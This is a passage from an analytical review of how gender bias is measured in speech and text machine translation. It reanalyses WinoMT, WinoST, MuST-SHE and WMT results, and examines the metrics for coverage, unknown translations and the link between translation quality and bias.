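The difference in accuracy almost disappears when the speech system is compared with SYSTRAN. The speech system scored 2.4 points higher in German and 0.4 to 1.8 points lower in the other languages. With 3,888 sentences, chance alone could produce a difference of about 2 points between two equally good systems, so the two are practically tied.

However, SYSTRAN's gender gap (ΔG) was 21 to 33 points larger than the speech system's in every language, and its scores resemble those of the imaginary always-masculine translator. Someone who compared the speech system only with SYSTRAN might have concluded that speech translation was as accurate as text translation and much fairer to women. That conclusion would have been as poorly founded as the opposite one, because both would rest on one text system.

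The results for the academic models are less consistent. In German, the speech system had nearly the same accuracy as the model by Edunov and colleagues and smaller gender and stereotype gaps. In French, the model by Ott and colleagues was 6.2 points more accurate than the speech system and had a much smaller gender gap, but its stereotype gap was slightly larger.

There are 18 text results in these four languages, 16 from the commercial systems and 2 from the academic ones. The speech system was fairly consistently less accurate, scoring lower in 17 of the 18 comparisons, by anywhere from almost nothing to 23 points. It did not consistently show a larger gender gap, since its ΔG was smaller in 13 comparisons and its ΔS was smaller in 17.

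The text systems also differed widely from one another. In German, the most and least accurate commercial systems were 25.5 points apart, more than the 23.1 points between Microsoft and the speech system. In French and Spanish, the gap between the best and worst commercial systems was only slightly smaller than the gap between the best one and the speech system. These commercial systems all take written sentences as input, so the differences among them must come from something other than speech, such as their training data or design. The same factors could explain some or all of the speech system's lower accuracy.

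The German results also fit badly with the paper's explanation that weaker systems are more biased. The model by Edunov and colleagues had won a major competition and was surely a far better translator than a speech system with a BLEU score of 17.8, yet its gender accuracy was only 1.5 points higher. Translation quality may well affect gender accuracy, but these results don't show a simple relationship between the two.

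### How the claim changed between versions

The abstract of the first version, from 2020, reported that gender accuracy was "more than 23% lower" in speech translation than in text translation, and the main text called speech translation "much more biased". In percentage points, the figure is correct only for German, where the difference was 23.1. As a relative difference, it is correct for German (31% lower), French (32%) and Spanish (24%), but not for Italian (12%). The abstract did not mention that the text translation scores came from the best of several systems, or that speech translation did better on the stereotype gaps.

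The final version, which appeared in June 2022 at the Language Resources and Evaluation Conference, omits both phrases. Its abstract reports that Costa-jussà and colleagues tested a direct system on four language pairs and found inaccuracies that produced "gender-stereotyped translations", but it doesn't compare speech with text. The body still reports the speech system's accuracies and calls them "much lower" than those of text systems, but adds that speech translation also had lower quality. The slides for the conference talk leave out the text systems' scores and end with the same warning, that lower quality "may impact the gender translations as well".

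The final wording is closer to the evidence. A reader who knows only the 2020 abstract would think the largest difference in accuracy was typical, and might also think it measured bias.

### No common measure of quality

The warning about quality was sensible, but the study couldn't show how much quality mattered because nobody had measured it for both kinds of system. Costa-jussà and colleagues calculated BLEU for their speech system on TED talks, but Stanovsky and colleagues published no quality scores for the text systems. Nobody can calculate BLEU on WinoMT itself.

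The closest available comparison comes from Di Gangi and colleagues, who also trained text translation systems on MuST-C's transcripts and translations. These systems received human transcripts, so they did not have to recognise speech.

| BLEU on MuST-C | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech system in the WinoST study | 17.8 | 21.9 | 28.2 | 18.3 |
| Text system trained on MuST-C | 28.1 | 34.2 | 42.2 | 30.4 |

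The text systems scored 10 to 14 points higher even though their training translations came from the same collection. This large difference in quality therefore can't come from the greater amount of training data that text systems usually have. It is only a rough guide to how the speech system compares with the commercial services, which nobody scored on these talks. The commercial services may have been better than the text systems in the table because they had more training data, or worse because their developers did not build them specifically for TED talks.

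BLEU on TED talks is also an indirect guide to performance on WinoMT. The talks are natural speech on many subjects, while WinoMT consists of invented sentences about carpenters, nurses and housekeepers. A speech system may translate a science talk tolerably well and still fail to translate the word for an occupation that is rare in its training data. In the speech system's results, French had the highest BLEU score but only the third-highest gender accuracy, and German had the lowest BLEU score but the highest gender accuracy. BLEU scores in different languages aren't strictly comparable, so this mismatch doesn't rule out a connection between BLEU and gender accuracy, but it means that BLEU can't be used to correct the gender scores.

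Researchers could have separated the effects of speech and training data by running the text systems of Di Gangi and colleagues on the written WinoMT sentences. Those systems had learned from much the same translations as the speech system, with the same shortage of feminine forms, so any remaining difference in gender scores would have been due more to the audio. Researchers could also have tested a cascade, in which a commercial text system translates automatic transcripts of the WinoST recordings. Comparing its score with the same system's score on the written sentences would have shown how much recognition errors lowered it. Costa-jussà and colleagues did check a speech recogniser on the recordings and found few wrong pronouns, but they didn't pass its transcripts to a translation system.

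## How failed translations are counted as gender errors

A translation shows a person's gender only if it mentions the person. If a system translates "hairdresser" as "hair salon", or leaves the hairdresser out, there is no masculine or feminine noun for the person to check. WinoMT's scoring software labels such sentences "unknown", and each one lowers overall gender accuracy as much as translating a woman as a man. A weak system is likely to produce more of them than a strong one, so its gender accuracy can be lower even if both choose between masculine and feminine forms in the same way.

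### Why unknown genders count as errors

Stanovsky and colleagues didn't mention unknown sentences when they defined accuracy in 2019. A year later, Kocmi and colleagues stated the rule that these sentences count as errors, and compared it with leaving them out. Leaving them out would give each system a test of a different size and a different balance of men and women, depending on how well it translated. Counting them as errors keeps the test the same for every system, but a system loses points whenever the scoring software makes a mistake. Kocmi and colleagues kept the rule because WinoMT already used it.

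Leaving out the sentences without a recognisable noun would also let a system score well despite failing on most of the test. A system that produced a recognisable noun in only ten of the 3,888 sentences, and got the gender right in all ten, would score 100%.

The drawback is that one number then covers both gender errors and failed translations. Leaving the hairdresser out of a sentence is a serious mistake, but not one about gender, and a system that does so equally often for men and women favours neither.

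Many unknown sentences aren't translation failures. When Kocmi and colleagues first extended the test to Czech and Polish, the existing software found no gender in 10–15% of sentences. Their lists of occupation forms reduced this to about 3%, so the software had caused most of the original failures. They attributed most of the remaining cases to the translations, but the lists still missed a few legitimate translations, such as a Czech sentence with "the baker's disgusting kitchen", where the baker appears only as an adjective.

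Some nouns have the same form for men and women. The Czech version of the test counts one such noun, *vedoucí* ("supervisor"), as correct whichever gender the sentence requires. Italian *l'analista* ("the analyst") is also the same for both, but if the software detects no gender in it, the standard rule counts it as an error, even when the translation is correct.

The software can also detect a gender when the translation has failed. "Hair salon" is neuter in Czech, but the Spanish word, *peluquería*, is feminine. If the alignment program matches *peluquería* to "hairdresser", the software may record a female hairdresser. The share of unknown sentences is therefore only a rough guide to how often a translation fails to mention the person.

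### How much the rule changes published scores

To see whether the rule distorted their results, Kocmi and colleagues compared the unknown rates for men and women, averaged over all systems. The rates were 1.33% and 1.30% in Czech, 1.61% and 1.38% in German, 1.37% and 1.84% in Polish, and 12.89% and 13.53% in Russian. Because the rates for men and women were so close, they concluded that the rule shouldn't skew the analysis.

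The two Czech figures together equal 90 of the 3,418 Czech sentences, which is the average number of unknowns per system, so they seem to be shares of the whole test rather than of the men or women in it. If the Russian figures are also shares of the whole test, the software found no gender in about a quarter of all Russian sentences. All eight Russian systems scored below 50% in overall gender accuracy, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the rule was partly responsible.

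The rule may also affect some systems more than others, even if the averages for men and women are similar. The Czech system with the lowest BLEU score, zlabs-nlp, had 248 unknown sentences, nearly three times the average of 90. Its BLEU score was 20.3, and the next-lowest was 25.3.

The 248 sentences had only a modest effect on Zlabs-nlp's gender accuracy, though. Leaving them out, about 7% of the test, would raise its accuracy from 49.9% to about 54%. The average Czech system would go from about 71% to 72%, so the difference would shrink from 21 points to 19. In most of its roughly 1,700 errors, Zlabs-nlp produced a recognisable noun in the wrong gender.

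The weakest translator does not always have the most unknowns. Manna and colleagues found no gender in 9.4% of Llama 2's Italian translations, 10.3% of those by TowerBase (a version of Llama 2 with further training on multilingual text) and 12.8% of TowerInstruct's. TowerInstruct had the most thorough translation training of the three and was the most accurate on gender. Almost a third of its errors were unknowns. Excluding unknowns would raise TowerInstruct's accuracy from 58.6% to about 67%, and Llama 2's from 48.9% to about 54%, so counting unknowns as errors makes TowerInstruct's lead look smaller here.

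Manna and colleagues did not investigate why TowerInstruct had more unknowns. They point out that researchers rarely report unknowns and often run the scoring software without looking into them. Their conclusions hold even if every unknown was a correct translation, in which case the three models would score about 58%, 58% and 71%.

The rule can make a larger difference when the software works less well. Kappl (2025), in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, translated 288 WinoMT sentences into German and used them to test six systems that translate from German into other languages. German marks gender on the noun, so a system given *die Managerin* ("the manager", feminine) doesn't need a pronoun to know that the manager is a woman. The appendix reports each accuracy twice, with and without the unknown sentences, and the two figures together give the share of unknowns. It ranges from about 3%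 for SYSTRAN in Spanish to 34% for Amazon in Ukrainian. Two of the comparisons change considerably:

| Target language | System | Accuracy, unknowns as errors | Accuracy, unknowns left out | Share unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | SYSTRAN | 70.9% | 82.2% | 14% |
| Italian | DeepL | 61.9% | 81.2% | 24% |
| Ukrainian | Google | 46.5% | 66.4% | 30% |
| Ukrainian | Microsoft | 48.2% | 62.1% | 22% |

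SYSTRAN's lead over DeepL in Italian falls from 9.0 points to 1.0, and Google and Microsoft change places in Ukrainian. Neither order in Ukrainian is reliable, because chance could easily produce a 4-point difference with only 288 sentences. The Italian result is more informative, because nearly all of SYSTRAN's lead came from sentences in which the software found no gender.

Kappl suspects that the alignment program had trouble with complex German sentences, so many of the unknowns may have been good translations. The study's main result is the same under both ways of counting. GPT-4o-mini, the only large language model in the test, had the highest accuracy in all seven target languages.

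### Two systems that choose gender in the same way

A hypothetical example shows how the rule affects each score. Two systems translate sentences about 100 men and 100 women. When either system produces a recognisable noun, it gets the gender right for 90% of the men and 60% of the women. The systems differ only in coverage. The first produces a recognisable noun for 95% of the people and the second for 70%, and each fails equally often for men and women.

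On average, the first system gets the gender right for 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 men and 0.95 × 60 = 57 women, for an overall gender accuracy of 71%. The second gets it right for 63 men and 42 women, or 53%. The difference of almost 19 points comes entirely from missing nouns.

The difference between men and women changes in the other direction, from 28.5 points for the first system to 21 for the second. Someone who looked only at this difference might conclude that the weaker system was fairer.

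ΔG leads to the opposite conclusion. F1 is equal to twice the number of correct forms, divided by the sum of two counts: the forms the system wrote in that gender, and the people who should have had that gender. The first system writes 123.5 masculine forms, 85.5 for men and 38 for women, and 66.5 feminine forms, 57 for women and 9.5 for men. The second writes 91 masculine forms and 49 feminine ones. The F1 scores are therefore:

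| | 95% covered | 70% covered |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine F1 | 2 × 85.5 / (123.5 + 100) = 76.5 | 2 × 63 / (91 + 100) = 66.0 |
| Feminine F1 | 2 × 57 / (66.5 + 100) = 68.5 | 2 × 42 / (49 + 100) = 56.4 |
| ΔG | 8.0 | 9.6 |

Missing nouns lower recall but leave precision unchanged, because an omitted noun doesn't add a wrong masculine or feminine form to the output. Feminine recall was already low, so the feminine score drops by 12 points and the masculine score by only about 10.5.

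Lower coverage can raise or lower ΔG. For the same system that gets 90% of men and 60% of women right, ΔG is 7.7 at full coverage, rises to about 10 when the system covers half the people, and then falls, reaching zero when it covers nobody. For a system with a much stronger masculine default, which gets 95% of men but only 20% of women right, ΔG falls slightly, from 37.1 at 95% coverage to 35.9 at 70%. A reader therefore can't correct a published ΔG for poor coverage by subtracting a fixed amount, and may not even know whether to adjust it up or down.

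Stanovsky and colleagues describe ΔS as a difference in F1, but Kappl checked their published code and found that it uses accuracy. If failures are equally common in stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, ΔS shrinks in proportion to coverage. A system with a ΔS of 30 at full coverage would have a ΔS of 28.5 at 95% coverage and 21 at 70%, even though it relied on stereotypes just as much.

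Counting missing nouns as gender errors may explain part of the small stereotype gaps (ΔS) of the speech system that Costa-jussà and colleagues tested, but it can't explain the German result. Missing nouns alone could reduce Microsoft's ΔS of 30.2 to the speech system's 1.5 only if the speech system included the noun in about 5% of its translations. It got the gender right in 51%, so it must have included the noun in at least that many.

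### Coverage and conditional gender accuracy

Researchers can count missing words separately from words with the wrong gender. MuST-SHE, the test set drawn from TED talks, makes this possible because linguists marked every word in its human translations that shows a person's gender. They also wrote a second version in which each of these words has the opposite gender. In the Italian translation of "I was born and brought up in Mumbai", for example, a woman's *nata* and *cresciuta* become *nato* and *cresciuto*.

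Bentivogli and colleagues counted how many of the marked words a system produced in the correct form and how many in the opposite form. Each marked word could match only once, so a system gained nothing by repeating it. They reported both counts as percentages of all marked words, along with the difference between them.

Gaido and colleagues objected that a low score on the correct words has two possible causes. The system may have written *nato* for *nata*, or it may have used another verb. They therefore proposed two measures:

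coverage = (correct forms + opposite forms) / all marked words

conditional gender accuracy = correct forms / (correct forms + opposite forms)

If a system translates the sentence as *Sono nato e ho vissuto a Mumbai* ("I was born and lived in Mumbai"), it produces one of the two marked words, but in the wrong gender. Its coverage is 50% and its conditional gender accuracy is zero. With *nata* instead of *nato*, coverage would still be 50%, but conditional gender accuracy would be 100%. If conditional gender accuracy is below 50% over a whole test, the system writes the wrong gender more often than the right one.

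Multiplying coverage by conditional gender accuracy gives the share of all marked words that are correct. In the constructed example, both systems have a conditional gender accuracy of 75%, but the first covers 95% of the marked words and the second 70%, so the shares are 71% and 53%. Bentivogli and colleagues reported correct forms minus opposite-gender forms, a difference that also depends on coverage. For the women in the example, it is 19 points for the first system and 14 for the second, although both get the gender right for 60% of the women they cover.

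Real text systems can differ in the same way. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *Test Suites Task*, scored 11 text systems on 200 TED talk segments that they had added to MuST-SHE for translation into German. Two anonymised online services, ONLINE-G and ONLINE-W, had almost the same conditional gender accuracy, 78.9% and 79.3%, but ONLINE-G covered 77.1% of the marked words and ONLINE-W only 67.9%. ONLINE-G therefore got about 61% of all marked words right and ONLINE-W about 54%. Counting every missing word as a gender error would put ONLINE-G 7 points ahead, even though ONLINE-W was slightly more accurate on the words it covered.

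Even ONLINE-G, which had the highest coverage of the 11 systems, missed almost a quarter of the marked words. A system can miss a marked word and still translate correctly, because a good translation often uses different words from the human one. Gaido and colleagues read the output of three speech systems for 100 segments and found that only about a third of the missing words were translation errors. In one of these, "When I was a kid" became *Quand j'ai été tuée* ("When I was killed") in French. In the other two-thirds, the translation was fluent and had the right meaning. For example, two systems wrote *selezionata* ("selected"), with the correct feminine ending, where the human translator had written *eletta* ("elected"). In another case, "paralyzed me" became *mi paralizzò*, which doesn't mark gender.

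Low coverage therefore partly reflects wording. Counting missing words as gender errors would penalise a system for valid synonyms, including ones in the right gender, and for phrasing that avoids gender. Conditional gender accuracy excludes these cases, so the system gets no credit for them either.

Conditional gender accuracy is also calculated on a different set of words for each system, a drawback that Kocmi and colleagues saw in leaving out unknown sentences. Imagine that half of 100 feminine words are easy, with 80% correct, and half are hard, with 40% correct. A system that covers all of them scores 60%. Another system is equally accurate on each kind of word but covers only 45 of the easy words and 25 of the hard ones. It gets 36 + 10 = 46 of its 70 words right, or 66%, and looks better because it missed more of the hard words. Researchers can avoid this by comparing two systems only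 on words that both cover, but this leaves out the words that either one missed.

A system may also miss feminine and masculine words at different rates. The basic speech system that Gaido and colleagues built covered 58.8% of feminine and 53.7% of masculine words in Italian, but 60.5% of feminine and 63.6% of masculine words in French. These differences are small and go in opposite directions, but a larger one could itself be a form of bias. For example, if a system never learned the feminine word for "mechanic" and mistranslates the noun whenever the mechanic is a woman, conditional gender accuracy excludes those cases.

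### What the relative gap corrects

The relative gap is a simpler correction that doesn't require coverage figures. Papi and colleagues define it for any score as

relative gap = 100 × (*A* − *B*) / *A*

where *A* is the score for one group and *B* the score for the other. They use the formula to compare clean with noisy recordings and standard with regional accents, as well as men with women.

In the constructed example, the relative gap in accuracy is 100 × (85.5 − 57) / 85.5 = 33% for the first system and 100 × (63 − 42) / 63 = 33% for the second. Coverage multiplies both *A* and *B*, so it cancels out, and the relative gap is the same as if both systems covered everyone, 100 × (90 − 60) / 90.

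The cancellation works for accuracy but not for F1, which Papi and colleagues use on WinoST. The same two systems have relative F1 gaps of 10.5% and 14.5%. A system that loses more nouns can therefore have a larger relative F1 gap even if it treats men and women exactly as the other system does.

Even for accuracy, the cancellation works only if both groups lose the same *proportion* of their correct translations. If a system's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% for men and from 60% to 40% for women, the absolute difference is still 30 points, but the relative gap grows from 33% to 43%, because men lose 22% of their correct translations and women lose a third. This could happen if the lost nouns were mostly ones whose gender the system would have got right. Whether the system has become more unequal then depends on whether one compares points or proportions.

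Comparing error rates instead of accuracy gives yet another result. When accuracy is 90% for men and 60% for women, the error rates are 10% and 40%, so women are four times as likely to get a wrong or missing form. When accuracy is 70% and 40%, the error rates are 30% and 60%, so women are only twice as likely to get one. The relative gap in accuracy has grown, while the ratio of error rates has halved. Researchers who report a relative gap therefore need to publish both groups' scores too, so readers can see where the change comes from.

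Unequal coverage causes a similar problem. If the second system covered 70% of men but only 60% of women, it would get 63% of men and 36% of women right, and the relative gap would again be 43%. A system that covers both groups equally but uses masculine forms for women more often could have the same gap.

### Three ways to use a system's own baseline

Measuring each system "relative to its own baseline" can mean three different things. One is to compare the differences within each system instead of the systems' accuracies. Costa-jussà and colleagues did this when they compared speech and text on ΔG and ΔS. Another is to look only at the words a system covers and ask how often their gender is right. The third is to divide the difference between men and women by the score for men. In the constructed example, these methods lead to different conclusions:

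| | 95% covered | 70% covered |
|---|---|---|
| Overall gender accuracy | 71% | 53% |
| Masculine minus feminine accuracy | 28.5 points | 21 points |
| ΔG | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Conditional gender accuracy, masculine | 90% | 90% |
| Conditional gender accuracy, feminine | 60% | 60% |
| Relative gap in accuracy | 33% | 33% |
| Relative gap in F1 | 10.5% | 14.5% |

A system's own ΔG and ΔS remove the least of the effect of failed translations. They cancel only what lowers both groups' scores by the same number of points, and a loss of coverage doesn't lower them equally. Conditional gender accuracy excludes the missing words directly, but requires a count of them. The relative gap in accuracy gives the same result without a count, but only if men and women lose equal proportions.

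None of the three methods corrects for missed pronouns. The two imaginary translators have the same masculine default, but one catches the pronoun in 80% of sentences and the other in 50%. Even if both covered every noun, their relative gaps in accuracy would be 20% and 50%, and their conditional gender accuracies for women would differ just as much. If a speech system recognizes *she* less reliably than a text system does, the resulting difference in scores will remain after any correction for coverage.

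### Lost occupations and lost pronouns in WinoST

Costa-jussà and colleagues collected some evidence on which of these problems is more common in speech. They ran their most accurate speech recogniser on the WinoST recordings and compared its transcripts with the original English.

The recogniser was 74.5% accurate on the WinoST sentences, but its errors included 680 misspelled professions. Costa-jussà and colleagues report that it got 98.72% of the pronouns right once they discarded these. They concluded that speech recognition shows little gender bias of this kind.

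The published numbers don't quite match. An accuracy of 74.5% on 3,888 sentences means about 2,897 were correct. Removing the 680 misspellings leaves 3,208 sentences and raises the accuracy to 90.3%, not 98.72%, so the 98.72% must have a different base. Removing the 240 neutral sentences as well would give 97.6%, which is close but still not the same. The paper doesn't explain the calculation, so 98.72% is best treated as a separate measurement of pronouns, not as the first score with the misspellings removed.

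Even so, the check suggests that the recogniser made far more errors on professions than on pronouns. It misspelled the profession in 17.5% of the sentences but got only about 1.3% of the pronouns wrong. Pronouns are short but very common, while many of the occupations in WinoMT are probably rare in TED talks. In these recordings, the recogniser usually transcribed the pronoun that indicated gender correctly, but more often misspelled the noun that should have carried the gender.

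The direct speech system may have had similar trouble, because its encoder was also first trained on speech recognition, but the check doesn't measure how often it did. A transcript with one wrong letter counts as a misspelling, although a direct system might still translate the word correctly. A system can also recognise a pronoun but connect it with the wrong person. The recordings are easy to understand because they have one American speaker and professionally processed sound, so pronouns may be harder to recognise in ordinary speech.

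A rough calculation shows how much lost occupations could matter. It assumes that the speech system produced no recognisable gender in 17.5% of sentences, that the most accurate commercial text system always produced one, and that the two were otherwise equally good at choosing gender. The speech system's accuracy would then be 17.5% below the text system's in relative terms:

| | Text accuracy | Expected speech accuracy | Actual speech accuracy |
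|---|---|---|---|
| German | 74.1% | 61.1% | 51.0% |
| Spanish | 59.4% | 49.0% | 45.2% |
| French | 63.6% | 52.5% | 43.2% |
| Italian | 42.4% | 35.0% | 37.3% |

Lost occupations would account for more than the whole difference in Italian, almost three-quarters of it in Spanish, and a little over half in German and French. The true shares could be lower, because the text systems must have had some unknown sentences too, or higher, because the speech system could also have lost correctly heard nouns in translation. Costa-jussà and colleagues did not report how many of the speech system's translations the scoring software had labelled unknown, so these shares are estimates rather than measurements.

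## Whether weaker systems favour masculine forms more

Costa-jussà and colleagues suggested that "lower system performance implies higher biases" as a possible reason for their speech system's low gender accuracy, but they did not test it. Part of the link comes from counting missing nouns as gender errors. The remark also implies that, even when a weak translator produces the noun, it writes the masculine form more often than a good translator would. Results from other text and speech systems between 2020 and 2026 support this only in part.

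### What a missed pronoun does to the scores

The usual argument is that a weak system often misses the pronoun and has to guess the gender. It guesses masculine because its training data contained more masculine forms than feminine ones. These guesses are right for men and wrong for women, so ΔG rises. ΔS stays small because the system guesses masculine regardless of the stereotype attached to an occupation, even for nurses.

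A small calculation shows what this argument assumes. Suppose a system uses the pronoun in a share *u* of the sentences and guesses in the rest. For people in male-dominated occupations it always guesses masculine. For people in female-dominated occupations it guesses feminine in a share *g* of cases. If the test is balanced and the system always produces a recognisable noun, then

overall gender accuracy = (1 + *u*) / 2

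masculine accuracy − feminine accuracy = (1 − *u*)(1 − *g*)

ΔS = (1 − *u*) *g*

Accuracy depends only on *u*, because half of all guesses on a balanced test are right whichever gender the system favours. The two differences add up to 1 − *u*, the share of missed pronouns, and *g* determines how that share is split between them.

| Pronoun used (*u*) | Feminine guesses in female-dominated occupations (*g*) | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
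|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 90% | 0.8 | 12 |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 5.1 | 30 |
| 10% | 60% | 55% | 16.7 | 54 |
| 10% | 10% | 55% | 43.6 | 9 |

From the first row to the third, the systems miss more pronouns and both gaps grow. Only the system in the last row has a large ΔG and a small ΔS. It misses no more pronouns than the one above it, but when it does miss one, it hardly ever uses a feminine form, even for nurses and housekeepers. A system that misses pronouns therefore produces the pattern the argument predicts only if it also hasn't learned which occupations usually take feminine forms, or can't produce those forms.

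### The systems of WMT 2020

Kocmi and colleagues provided the largest early test of the link between quality and bias. They ran WinoMT on the text systems entered in the news translation task of the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), the field's main evaluation campaign, and on four anonymised online services. This gave 47 results in Czech, German, Polish and Russian. They then calculated how closely the gender scores followed BLEU on the campaign's news texts:

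| | Correlation with BLEU | Correlation with overall gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Overall gender accuracy | 0.66 | – |
| ΔG | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| ΔS | 0.21 | 0.58 |

Systems with higher BLEU scores were more accurate on gender and had smaller gender gaps (ΔG). The correlation between BLEU and ΔG was −0.72, so BLEU accounts for about half of the variation in ΔG. The correlation with ΔS was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation and could easily be chance with 47 results.

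The best and worst systems in Czech and Polish fit the argument about missed pronouns well:

| | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech, most accurate (CUNI-DocTransformer) | 83.6% | 2.2 | 22.7 |
| Czech, largest ΔS (eTranslation) | 70.9% | 11.0 | 34.5 |
| Czech, least accurate (zlabs-nlp) | 49.9% | 38.3 | 16.3 |
| Polish, most accurate (SRPOL) | 71.2% | 12.0 | 27.6 |
| Polish, least accurate (zlabs-nlp) | 46.1% | 50.3 | 4.3 |

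Kocmi and colleagues concluded that better systems make fewer errors overall but rely more often on stereotypes. The Czech results suggest a more complicated pattern, because ΔS rose with accuracy and then fell. It was between 16 and 26 for the four least accurate systems, between 28 and 35 for the next six, and between 23 and 24 for the best two.

The formulas above imply that CUNI-DocTransformer used the pronoun in roughly two-thirds of the sentences, eTranslation in about four out of ten, and zlabs-nlp in fewer than one out of ten, excluding its 248 sentences without a recognisable gender. When they did not use the pronoun, the first two chose the feminine for female-dominated occupations more than half the time, and zlabs-nlp about a fifth of the time. These shares predict ΔG values of about 2, 7 and 40, reasonably close to the published ones. On this reading, zlabs-nlp rarely followed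 stereotypes because it rarely wrote feminine forms. eTranslation, the middling system, had learned which occupations are typically female but still missed many pronouns. CUNI-DocTransformer, the best of the three, guessed in a similar way but used the pronoun more often.

*Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, by Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), found a related pattern in language models tested on working out whom a pronoun referred to. Larger models made fewer errors, but the pronoun's gender caused 20% of the errors in the smallest version of DeBERTa and 41% in the largest. All of these gender-related errors followed the stereotype. Because the largest version made fewer errors overall, its higher share doesn't mean that it made more stereotyped errors. The models also weren't translating, so the finding parallels the WMT results but doesn't confirm them.

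The WMT correlations also combine four languages, and ΔG varied widely between languages. One online service had a ΔG of 0.1 in German, 21.7 in Czech and 37.8 in Polish. Polish has no standard feminine form for 16 of the test's occupations, including "mechanic", "engineer" and "surgeon". A translator can put *pani* ("Mrs") in front of the masculine noun, which the test accepts, but the systems marked the person as female in only 1.5% of these cases. This raises ΔG for every Polish system, regardless of its quality.

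### Faster translation with nearly the same BLEU score

Comparing different systems can't show whether poor quality causes the bias, because the systems differ in many ways at once. In *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021) instead sped up one design of text translation system in several ways, each of which slightly lowers quality. They used fewer decoder layers, stored the model's numbers with less precision, and used a simple average in place of part of the decoder's attention to the words it had already produced. They also tried greedy search, in which the decoder keeps only the most likely next word instead of comparing several possible continuations.

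The gender test used short, generated English sentences with an obvious cue to the person's gender, such as "That physician is a funny lady!" Of these, 1,332 fit occupational stereotypes and as many contradicted them. The translations were checked against a list of Spanish and German occupation names. Together, the speed-ups cut translation time from about an hour to 11 or 12 minutes.

| | Spanish, original | Spanish, fastest | German, original | German, fastest |
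|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 33.2 | 31.1 | 27.2 | 24.7 |
| Men in male-dominated occupations | 88.2% | 82.3% | 74.2% | 70.3% |
| Women in male-dominated occupations | 41.7% | 29.5% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| Women in female-dominated occupations | 69.4% | 58.7% | 57.5% | 46.3% |
| Men in female-dominated occupations | 48.1% | 43.4% | 52.3% | 36.7% |

In German, BLEU fell by 9% in relative terms, while accuracy in male-dominated occupations fell by 53% for women and only 5% for men. Most of the drop for women came from the fast system producing the noun but more often making it masculine. Lower coverage could explain some of the drop, because lost or garbled nouns also count as failures. But the men's sentences name the same occupations, so if the fast system had simply stopped producing the word for "mechanic", accuracy for men would have fallen about as much.

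Accuracy also fell for men in female-dominated occupations, especially in German, where it dropped by 30%. A stronger masculine default would have raised it. The fast German system must therefore have been relying more on stereotypes as well, or losing the names of these occupations.

Among the individual speed-ups, the size of the quality loss does not predict the harm. Greedy search lowered BLEU by half a point in each language but barely changed accuracy for women in male-dominated occupations, which rose by one point in Spanish and fell by two in German. The averaged attention lowered BLEU by only 0.1 points in German, yet accuracy for these women fell from 31.6% to 23.9%, while accuracy for men in the same occupations rose by a point.

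These 2021 results for text systems show that a change which hardly affects general quality can make a system much worse for women. But not every loss of quality has this effect, as greedy search shows.

### Word pieces and training time in direct speech translation

A decoder usually produces its translation in fragments of words, and the choice of fragments also affects the gender forms in the translation. For *How to Split* (2021), Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues trained direct speech translation systems that differed only in how they split the French or Italian output. The standard method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), builds fragments by repeatedly merging the letter sequences that most often occur together. The simplest alternative is to generate one letter at a time.

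The table compares these two with a combined system, which trains a BPE decoder and a letter decoder on the same encoder and uses the BPE decoder's output. BLEU is the average over two sets of TED talks. The other columns give conditional gender accuracy on MuST-SHE, so missing words don't affect them.

| | BLEU | All words | Feminine, speaker herself | Feminine, with a content cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
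| French, BPE | 28.3 | 65.2% | 37.2% | 61.2% |
| French, letters | 26.9 | 68.9% | 48.2% | 65.9% |
| French, combined | 28.5 | 68.0% | 40.6% | 67.0% |
| Italian, BPE | 21.6 | 67.5% | 33.2% | 60.3% |
| Italian, letters | 21.0 | 71.7% | 48.3% | 64.7% |
| Italian, combined | 22.3 | 70.1% | 52.2% | 59.6% |

The character-based systems had lower BLEU scores but chose the right gender more often, which is the opposite of what would be expected if weaker systems favoured masculine forms more. The combined system beat the BPE system on both BLEU and overall gender accuracy in both languages, so there is no fixed trade-off between the two measures.

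It is less clear why splitting words into letters helps. In the training data, the feminine form was rarer than the masculine for over 86% of the gendered words in the test, so the researchers expected BPE to split feminine words into more pieces and make them harder to produce. For text translation, *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (2023) found that feminine occupation names do tend to have more pieces. But the number of pieces did not explain the results of the speech experiments. Of the five splitting methods tested, the one that lengthened French feminine words the most was among the best at producing them. After reading 50 outputs from each system, Gaido and colleagues suggested that what matters is whether the gender ending is a separate piece. BPE splits French *adoptée* ("adopted", feminine) into *adop* and *tée*, so the final *e* that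 makes it feminine is not a separate piece. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2022), in *On the Dynamics of Gender Learning in Speech Translation*, followed the same two kinds of speech system through training, testing them after every pass through the data. This comes close to comparing a weak system with a strong one that has the same design and data. BLEU and coverage rose quickly and began to level off after about 20 passes. The systems had largely learned masculine forms after 15% of their training, whereas feminine forms improved late and were often still improving when training stopped. Developers who stop training as soon as general quality levels off may therefore get a system that is worse for women than it needed to be.

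The difference between the genders did not shrink as the systems improved. After one pass through the training data, when the translations were almost useless, the BPE systems got about 65% of the masculine words they covered right and about 40% of the feminine ones, a difference of 25 points. When these systems were at their best, the difference was 26 points in French, 29 in Italian and 32 in Spanish. The gap widened more clearly in the letter-based systems, which began at around 50% for both genders in French and Italian. The best Italian version got 87% of masculine words right and 53% of feminine ones, so the masculine default emerged as translation improved.

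A system can lose a correct feminine form as training continues. In one example, a speaker says of her sister Claire that "she became a young mother, and a master at getting things done". Early in training, the Spanish BPE system translated "a master" as the feminine *una maestra*. It later switched to the masculine *un maestro*, and near the end to *un amo* and *un dueño*, which are also masculine and wrongly take "master" to mean an owner. Nouns were the hardest words throughout. In French, both systems got the gender of only about 40% of feminine nouns right, and a content cue in the sentence did not help.

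### Better use of the pronoun with the same masculine default

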